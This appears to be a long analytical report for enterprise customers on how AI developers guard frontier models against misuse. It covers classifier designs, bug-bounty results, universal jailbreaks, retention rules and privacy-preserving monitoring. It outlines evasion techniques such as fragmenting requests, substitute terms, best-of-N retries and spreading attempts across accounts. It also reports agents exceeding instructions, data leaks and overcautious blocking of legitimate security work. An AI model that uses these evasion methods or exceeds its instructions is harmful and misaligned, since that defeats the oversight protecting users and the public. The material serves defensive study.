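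Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, to try to make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a single technique, depending on how many of the questions the technique got the model to answer. A grading model scored each answer against a checklist for that question, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from an unguarded model. Anthropic told participants how the system worked and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

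Anthropic estimates that the participants put in more than 3,000 hours, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. Under the stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, the most successful participant answered six questions across all reports.

Sharma and colleagues argue that someone with no expertise needs reliable help at nearly every step of making a weapon. If an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. This calculation is only illustrative, since real steps vary in difficulty and an attacker can look some of them up elsewhere. The need for reliable help is why developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field.

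The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to sell. For a second version, the team wrote many more permitted categories and used a smaller underlying model. This version blocked more than 95% of automated attacks on chemical-weapons questions, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. That refusal rate was tolerable, but the bounty hunters never attacked this version, so their results don't show how well it would resist determined people.

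The bounty also exposed an ordinary software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on this fault. A developer has to test the whole deployment, because even when a classifier works well, harmful text can reach the user if the surrounding software reacts too late.

### Making classifiers harder to fool and cheaper to run

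*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier design. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the input classifier by scattering it in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text. They could also get an answer past the output classifier by having the model use substitute terms that made sense only alongside the question, which that classifier did not see.

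Disguises like these make the model perform worse, so its answers are less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The gap between those two results worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could design a disguise that reduces performance less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce that, they arranged classifiers in two stages. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange, then passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it never refuses anything itself.

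The first stage of the final design is a linear probe. It takes numbers that the model already computes while generating text, multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results to get a score. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model.

Training a probe takes some care, because a harmful answer often opens with harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot set off the alarm. They also weight each position in the text by exp(z), which concentrates the training on the places where the probe is surest of harm and avoids penalising it for passing an innocent opening. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 gives a second score, and the system decides on

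z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is a technique that got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

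| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

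The reduction in compute is the best-supported result here. The evidence that the last system is more robust than the two-stage system is weaker, because testing found one vulnerability and the older rate would have produced only one or two in the same number of attempts. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but they measured only 0.073% for their own version of the earlier design, and the probe system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The rate is still very low, which shows that a developer can guard a narrow subject such as weapons of mass destruction with little disruption to other users.

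### Fable 5's safety margin

Cybersecurity is harder to guard because attackers and defenders do much the same work. Anthropic handles this in Claude Fable 5 by also blocking requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls this band of blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits weak jailbreaks, since an attacker who finds a slightly better disguise usually gets answers only to requests within the margin, and those answers are of little use.

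Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that a capability serves both attack and defence.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
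| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, security training | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

Legitimate customers lose the most when classifiers block high-risk dual-use work. Every week, security teams run penetration tests, which are attempts to break into a system with its owner's permission, and write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. The permission makes this work lawful, but a classifier can't reliably check it. The imaginary bank's loan officers will rarely run into these blocks, but its security team will, because Anthropic's list of high-risk work includes assessments of payment systems, interbank messaging and clearing.

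At launch, Anthropic said Fable's classifiers intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this counts every intervention, including correct ones, so fewer than 5% of sessions suffer a wrongful block. However, the average understates the effect on security teams if most of the interruptions fall on people like them. The rate is also far above the 0.05% of queries that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one session can contain many queries and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects, but the gap gives an idea of how much a wide margin increases interruptions.

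Anthropic can make its safeguards stricter or looser. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report led to the model's temporary withdrawal. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that it would also flag more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic had found in its own tests that several weaker models could find the same flaws, so the change seems to have made the model noticeably less convenient for customers while improving safety only slightly.

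In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, which had blocked almost all biology at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, interventions on biology fell by about 85%. Fable can now answer most everyday health questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful material but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection it gave up.

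### Falling back to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers and the user is told about the switch. The fallback model at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and by August flagged biology requests went to Opus 5. Fallback makes a wide safety margin more acceptable, since a harmless question that is flagged still gets a competent answer. Box, a business software company, says in its guide *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* that API customers have to configure fallback themselves.

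Fallback removes only the help that the stronger model could give and the weaker one could not. For Fable 5 that difference is large. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and Box reports that Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test of finding flaws in the Firefox browser, where Fable 5 scored zero. The Hacker News reports that nobody tried to evade the safeguards in Anthropic's internal evaluation, so the zero shows that the classifiers recognise an undisguised attack. In a separate check, an outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and got no harmful help with cyberattacks, though the check covered only single messages.

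### Verified users and suspended accounts

A verified-access programme supplies some of the context that a classifier lacks. The developer checks who an organisation is and what it does, then relaxes some blocks for it. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced wider access and plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

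OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier gives looser safeguards to defenders who have been verified and approved. OpenAI reports that with standard safeguards, Astra completes 2.4% of tasks that involve writing an exploit to prove a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised simulated attacks, the rate rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. The tier is still heavily restricted, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests.

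A company whose staff do this work has good reason to apply, because without approval it is paying for a model that refuses nearly all of that work. But a thief who takes over an approved account, or a dishonest employee who already has one, gets the same help. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue. It also keeps monitoring verified users.

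Account enforcement targets people who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI's systems may review it more deeply, and staff sometimes review it too. OpenAI can then add monitoring, tighten the blocks, suggest that the user apply for verified access, or suspend the account. This can catch a pattern of escalating requests that no single check would stop, provided someone compares requests over time. But it works slowly, and a banned attacker may open another account.

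Enforcement can also harm users who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI calls it a coarse tool and accepts that it will flag some valuable defensive work. The optional safety identifier lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole application, which seems a good reason for customers with many users to adopt it.

### How OpenAI guards Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model with this rating can, given suitable tools, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. In one supervised trial, Astra took 29 hours to produce a chain of exploits against a widely used web browser, then another 12 to adapt it to the official release, which had protections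 that the test version lacked.

OpenAI's classifiers, like Anthropic's, work in two stages. A fast first stage screens every conversation, and a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, examines the conversations it flags. But OpenAI's first stage checks only whether the subject is biology or cybersecurity, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors Astra's internal activations, using a method much like Anthropic's probe. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to resume.

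The bigger difference is that OpenAI trained Astra with two refusal settings. Accounts it considers higher risk get the stricter one, which rules out most dual-use cybersecurity help, while ordinary customers get the looser one. This seems better for ordinary customers than one cautious setting for everyone, but it depends on OpenAI judging accounts correctly, and an attacker can behave well for months to avoid being judged higher risk.

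OpenAI still warned that the safeguards would at first create more friction for legitimate users than it wanted, and that they might block work with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features at first.

SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, measured a similar trade-off in biology. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

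### How much effort a universal jailbreak takes

Published reports of how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak range from about six hours to nobody having managed it. The six-hour figure, reported by Digital Today, comes from work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a predecessor of GPT-5.6. The jailbreak drew out forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

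Anthropic, however, reported that an outside bug bounty for Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours before launch without producing a universal jailbreak, according to Contrast Security, a software security company. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of none. The probe-based system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* held out against attacks for an estimated 1,736 hours.

These totals are less informative than they seem because they combine the hours of many people with very different skills. The time the best attacker needed is more useful to a customer. Cunningham and colleagues report that four jailbreaks broke the earlier classifiers on all eight questions, and that these took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own account. The only jailbreak to do the same against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. No one found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system during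 its bounty, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is therefore modest evidence that none exists.

OpenAI relied heavily on automated testing for Astra. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private testing firms then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The firms had more information than ordinary attackers, including feedback on which layer of defence had blocked them, so their failure is stronger evidence than an ordinary user's would be. But OpenAI set the criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable.

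Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that this is a general problem. Developers grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished rules, and have a commercial reason to call a finding minor. OpenAI and Anthropic both require secrecy from participants in their bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, and Anthropic requires it even after a fix. Anthropic's separate cybersecurity programme for Fable 5 lets anyone submit without a secrecy agreement but pays nothing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

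Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more outside testing, but he also has first-hand knowledge of the process. The two authors say that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. They also report a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Both findings cast some doubt on the idea that only exceptional experts can find universal jailbreaks, at least in the weaker systems.

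Even when someone publicly claims a jailbreak, it can be hard to settle whether it is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker who announced a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch, which Anthropic denied was real. The severity scale that Anthropic and its partners have drafted may help with such disputes.

When planning, a customer should probably assume that skilled attackers can break a leading model's safeguards with between a day and a few weeks of concentrated work. Needing that much effort is enough to deter most people but not a government or a well-funded criminal group, so developers also watch for misuse after release.

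### What a customer can ask to see

The bank uses Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock, so it should ask for test results on that version, with the classifiers running as AWS runs them. Results from Anthropic's own service may not apply to Bedrock, as the fault with the 128 extra tokens illustrates. It also matters which layers a test included. Astra's 91.5% is for the model alone, while SecureBio's 82.9% includes the classifiers, so a buyer comparing the two might conclude that the classifiers made Astra worse.

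A useful report would state what counted as a successful attack, who carried out the tests and whether they were free to publish. It would also give the total hours of testing, how long the fastest successful attack took and how long the developer took to fix what testers found. Some material is already available to customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* mentions a whitepaper on how Anthropic protects enterprise data, available in the company's trust centre, the site where it keeps security documents.

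The bank can measure wrongful refusals better than any developer can. Its security team could run a few hundred of its own past requests through the model and count how many are blocked. That count would be much more useful than a published average across all users for deciding whether to apply for verified access.

None of this testing covers the bank's own files. Testers try to get instructions for a weapon in the bounties and a working exploit in the cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explicitly excludes techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt, because it does not regard them as a cybersecurity risk. A bank that had put confidential details in its system prompt would consider them a risk.

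OpenAI reports data leaks separately from jailbreaks. In simulated offices with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions, Astra exposed data improperly in 4.3% of tests. Adding a policy that tells the model when to ask for confirmation made no real difference to Astra, whose rate was then 4.5%, although it had cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. These are hard cases, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. But OpenAI invented the offices and their permissions, so a bank still has to test its own assistant, for example by logging in as a trader and asking for a client's takeover plans.

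## Deciding whether the developer may keep customer prompts

A developer can screen requests without storing them, but in June 2026 Anthropic decided this was not enough for its most capable models. It began requiring every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for no storage. Some of those customers refused to use the new model, and OpenAI promised its customers zero data retention. By September, Anthropic was offering exemptions.

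### What a check on a single request can miss

The simplest way past a safeguard is to keep trying. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings and needs only one of them to succeed. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

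1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attacker with a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard on each try has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 tries (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). A safeguard ten times as strong would cut that to about 5%, but an attacker whose software can make 5,000 tries would again have about a 39% chance.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the odds of the next one succeeding, which is rarely quite true. Suppose the 0.1% is an average over ten forbidden questions, nine of which the model never answers, however they are worded, and one of which it answers 1% of the time. An attacker who needs the answer to a particular question, picked at random from the ten, then has only about a 10% chance of getting it in 500 tries. The formula is a rough guide, and it tends to overstate the danger when some requests are much better guarded than others.

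If the developer suspends the attacker's account after 20 tries, the chance of a successful jailbreak in the first example falls from 39% to 2%. The developer can do this without keeping anyone's prompts. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can count how often they have flagged an account. Counting fails against someone who makes ten tries from each of fifty accounts, because each account looks like it belongs to an ordinary user whose harmless prompts were flagged by mistake. To link the accounts, a system has to compare the prompts sent from them.

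Splitting a task across conversations is harder to catch, since there may be no flags to count. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describing a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Cross-request monitoring (automated analysis of many requests together) can raise a suspicion about these questions, but a security engineer could ask them for good reasons, so someone still has to find out who is asking.

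AI agents can divide an attack among themselves without a human planning each step. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A check on any one of the helper agents would cover only that agent's part of the attack.

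Stored text can also protect the customer. Each request made with a stolen key may look like ordinary programming, and the best clue is a change in how the account behaves. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, says the company has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customer's own systems, data and staff. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the document on the security blog ai.rud.is.

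An incident in the same report shows that retention also helps when a developer's own safeguards fail. For eleven months, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked nothing in traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers, because of a setting that also stopped the system from logging flags. By the time Anthropic noticed, about 50,000 people had exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. Because it had kept the transcripts, Anthropic could then check them with a newer model, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

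### The rule of 9 June 2026

The rule took effect the day Anthropic released its first Covered Models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies on every platform that offers Covered Models, and AWS (2026) reminded its customers of this when Fable 5.1 was released. Anthropic announces each new Covered Model, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The previous terms still apply to older Claude models.

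In practice the rule affected only organisations that had arranged zero data retention, either directly with Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic already kept consumer conversations, and it told all other customers that nothing would change. Forrester, a research firm that advises businesses, warned that the rule overrode the existing agreements of organisations with zero retention. These organisations could keep zero retention for older models, but had to turn storage on wherever they wanted to use Fable.

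Anthropic keeps the text for at least 30 days, then deletes it automatically unless the law requires Anthropic to keep it or its safety systems have flagged it, in which case it may keep the text for up to two years. Anthropic has also reworded its promises about human access since the June edition of the same help page, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*.

| | June 2026 | Current page |
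|---|---|---|
| When staff may read stored text | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled process, "for example" after a flag for "potential harm" |
| Copying | Reviewers' tools prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned |
| Reasons to keep text past 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | A flag from automated systems or a legal duty |
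| Record of access | Tamper-proof log of every access | The same |

The new wording gives Anthropic more discretion. "For example" allows triggers that the page does not list, and an automated flag is a lower threshold than an investigation. Anthropic's page on Covered Models still refers to an investigation, so a customer cannot tell from the two pages which test applies. Anthropic's tools may well still prevent copying, but a customer that cares about this protection should get it written into the contract.

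The access log protects customers because reviewers cannot suppress or alter it. It is more useful to a customer that can read it, and Anthropic offers such logs to eligible organisations, along with encryption keys that the customer manages. The imaginary bank, however, reaches Fable through Amazon Bedrock, and AWS holds its stored text, so the bank needs to ask AWS about the same protections.

### Why customers objected

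Many customers have made commitments to their own customers about who holds their data. Regulated firms told Anthropic that if another company holds their data, they must notify all of their customers and update contracts. Anthropic replied that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, but this doesn't address their concern about who holds the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that a law firm or hospital may need to know that the developer does not have the data.

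Thieves can steal any data a developer stores, and courts can demand it. In 2025 the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it did not store their data.

The order shows that a deletion schedule can fail even when the developer intends to follow it. A bank that sends 10,000 prompts a day under a 30-day rule has about 300,000 stored with the developer at any time. If a court froze deletion for six months, the total would pass two million, even if the bank were not a party to the lawsuit. A court can also demand the bank's own records, but the bank would then know about the demand and could object.

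The risk of theft is harder to judge, because a developer's security depends partly on its suppliers, which customers have little way to inspect. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to unreleased models for about two weeks. They got no customer data.

Customers also objected to how much Anthropic decides for itself. DeepLearning.AI complains in an article that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed its criteria for judging something a "cyberattack" or "unsafe". Some secrecy is reasonable, since precise criteria would help attackers write prompts that narrowly avoid a flag. But a flag can extend storage of the text from a month to two years and allow a person to read it.

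Even a low error rate would then matter. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If monitoring wrongly flagged the bank's prompts at that rate, it would catch about 150 harmless exchanges a month, and the developer could accumulate 3,600 of them over two years. These would skew toward the work of the bank's security team, which writes about unpatched flaws and how someone might exploit them, because that text is the most likely to resemble an attack. The material the developer keeps longest could therefore be what a thief would most want.

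### The response to the rule

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the release while its lawyers studied the rule, according to a Verge report relayed by Reuters. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* reported the concern that staff might inadvertently share customer data or corporate details, which a rival could then access during an investigation. Microsoft also sells access to Fable on its own cloud, so its caution about its data was awkward for both companies.

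The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract-reasoning tests for AI systems, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. The tests rely on some questions staying private, and ARC Prize requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider it tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the foundation would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. As a result of the refusal, outsiders did not get an independent measurement of one of the most capable models available.

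DeepLearning.AI says that many businesses turned down Fable 5, but gives no number. Anthropic had predicted in its August Risk Report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks".

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it committed to keeping zero retention for eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because the law requires it to report such material. The commitment does not cover ChatGPT's consumer plans.

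OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some serious risks appear only across several interactions, and it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding them without showing customers' content to its staff. But that system was still being tested with early customers. For most other customers, OpenAI was relying on checks of individual interactions, so for the time being it was accepting the same gap that Anthropic had called too dangerous.

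Anthropic changed course at the start of September, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its scheme for letting customers hold monitoring data. It offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until the system was ready, but the 30-day retention rule is still the default for every Covered Model. Willing (2026) described Anthropic as backing away from its requirement, and the article's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change.

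The temporary exemption covers only a customer's own internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption at any time. The permanent replacement reached public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that it works on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but not yet on Microsoft's.

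### How strong the evidence is

Neither company appears to have published a count of the attacks it caught only because it had kept the text. Anthropic's Risk Report comes closest with "several", but that doesn't show how many attacks there were in total or how many a simple count of flags would have revealed.

Anthropic's case studies cannot settle whether it needs the 30-day rule. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. All the misuse took place on models outside the rule, apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic was managing without the rule. Anthropic could fairly answer that Fable had been available for less than three months and that its safeguards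 probably sent attackers elsewhere.

One case gives some support for a 30-day window. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an organisation's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Storing prompts for 30 days would have captured the whole campaign, whereas storing them for a day or two would have captured only fragments.

Storing prompts also helps only if they are analysed. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its own rating for misaligned behaviour all took place in internal traffic that its monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2%. Anthropic may examine far more of its customers' traffic. A customer deciding whether to accept the rule should still ask what share of its stored text any system analyses, because unexamined text carries the full risk of storage with almost none of the benefit.

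Anthropic called retention essential in August but was exempting eligible customers by September. Aaron Levie, Box's chief executive, had predicted that Anthropic would "see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*, which quotes him, calls the policy an unforced error. Commercial pressure clearly played a part, but the decision also implies that Anthropic thought it could tolerate a few months without stored text from organisations that it knew and that were using the model for internal work.

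Retention seems easiest to justify for accounts that anyone can open, where the developer does not know the user and nobody else monitors the account. A bank knows its staff and keeps its own logs, so a second copy held by the developer adds less protection. It still helps, because a trusted bank's key would be more useful to a thief than a new account. A bank that asks for zero retention should therefore search its own logs for signs of a stolen key or a misused agent, because the developer will have no stored prompts to search. Anthropic's original rule applied to all customers alike, and the published evidence was too thin to justify that.

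### Which work may use a model that keeps data

The customer has to decide this separately for each kind of work. The bank might sort its own as follows.

| Work | Use a model that stores prompts? |
|---|---|
| Public information, training material, code with no secrets in it | Yes |
| Internal documents without client data | Yes, once the contract settles who may read flagged text |
| Client files, as in the lending assistant | Only if the bank's duties and client contracts allow the company storing the text to hold it and, where necessary, read it |
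| Legal advice and unpublished takeover plans | No, unless the lawyers have approved the named reviewers; otherwise use zero retention or an older model |
| Reports on the bank's own security flaws | Preferably not, because monitoring is likely to flag them |

The decision is hardest for the lending assistant. If the bank already keeps its client files on Amazon's cloud, keeping another copy there for 30 days is a smaller change than sending one to a new company. But an AWS employee might now read a flagged prompt, and the bank's compliance department should approve this before the assistant goes live.

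The bank should check where the setting applies before turning anything on. On Anthropic's platform, zero retention is unavailable in any workspace that has access to a Covered Model, so a team that adds Fable to a shared workspace changes the retention terms for everyone in that workspace. Putting Fable in a separate workspace avoids this. On Microsoft's cloud, a customer with zero retention has to create a separate subscription. The bank should also review its settings before each upgrade, because the new model may be a Covered Model even if the old one was not.

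Zero retention also has gaps. Under Anthropic's terms, it does not cover beta products unless the contract includes them, and outside websites may keep what they receive in a web search. Files uploaded through the Files API stay on Anthropic's servers until the customer deletes them, regardless of the agreement. Some batch requests can also override zero retention. A programmer who uses one of these features could undo the protection the lawyers negotiated, so the bank should list the features its applications use and check them against the current terms.

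A customer that relies on the temporary exemption needs written confirmation of which models it covers and when it ends. Anthropic's page includes Fable 5.2, but AWS's version does not. AWS's version ends at the end of December 2026. If the bank has not moved to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards by then, it should have an older model ready for its most sensitive work.

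## Monitoring for misuse without developer staff reading the data

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a system that searches many requests for patterns of misuse without letting the developer's employees read the text. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) entered public beta in November 2026. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in August and planned to publish a technical white paper in September. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December, so outsiders know less about PSP than about EFS.

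Both systems rely on software to read text that the developer's staff are not allowed to read. Before depending on either system, a customer needs to know who runs the software and who has to deal with what it finds.

### EFS from prompt to flag

A bank that uses Anthropic's own service sends its prompts to Anthropic, which screens and answers them as usual. The prompts and answers then go into a cloud storage account that the bank owns. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer. Anthropic calls the stored material "Sealed Safety Data" in its documentation.

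The bank decides who may open this account. It can also encrypt the contents with a customer-managed key, which it creates in its cloud provider's key service and allows Anthropic to use. The provider's audit logs record everything Anthropic does with the key, according to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*. If the bank disables the key, then within about an hour Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* warns that a customer cannot remove or replace a key after attaching it, and that Anthropic cannot recover the data if the customer deletes the key, so the bank would be wise to practise in a test workspace.

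Automated systems then analyse what Anthropic calls a "rolling window" of traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. They can also detect an AI agent exceeding its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the window, and The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. If a bank deleted everything after two days, the software would have little to compare, so the bank and Anthropic need to agree on a minimum retention period.

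When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". The bank's security team can collect this from its storage account or through an API and feed it into the system it uses for other security alerts. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations itself before deciding what to do. Help Net Security quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, as saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

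For the imaginary bank's lending assistant, which runs on Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the detection instead. All the data stays within AWS's environment, so the bank should ask AWS about monitoring.

A customer can turn on each of three EFS options separately: storage in the customer's own account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A bank could apparently move the data into its own account and still leave human review by Anthropic on. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data.

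Some features also stop working. On Anthropic's own API, EFS customers with zero retention cannot use the hosted agent service or submit new batches, which are large sets of requests that the model processes in the background. With Covered Models, a customer-managed key turns off structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format that other software can read. A bank that processes thousands of loan files overnight might have to rebuild that job before switching.

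### What OpenAI receives under PSP

Under Private Safety Processing (PSP), customers with zero data retention keep their content on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In either case, OpenAI's automated systems examine related interactions together. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers.

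The main difference from EFS is that OpenAI also gets a signal. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own systems and may share the text with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's article mentions a similar signal to Anthropic, although Anthropic keeps the results of the classifiers that check individual requests.

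| | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Public beta since November 2026 | Previewed in August 2026, with rollout planned from September |
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure; storage at OpenAI in development |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it turns on that option | The customer, for content stored at OpenAI |
| What reads the content | Automated systems that Anthropic runs, or AWS or Google on the services they manage | OpenAI's automated systems |
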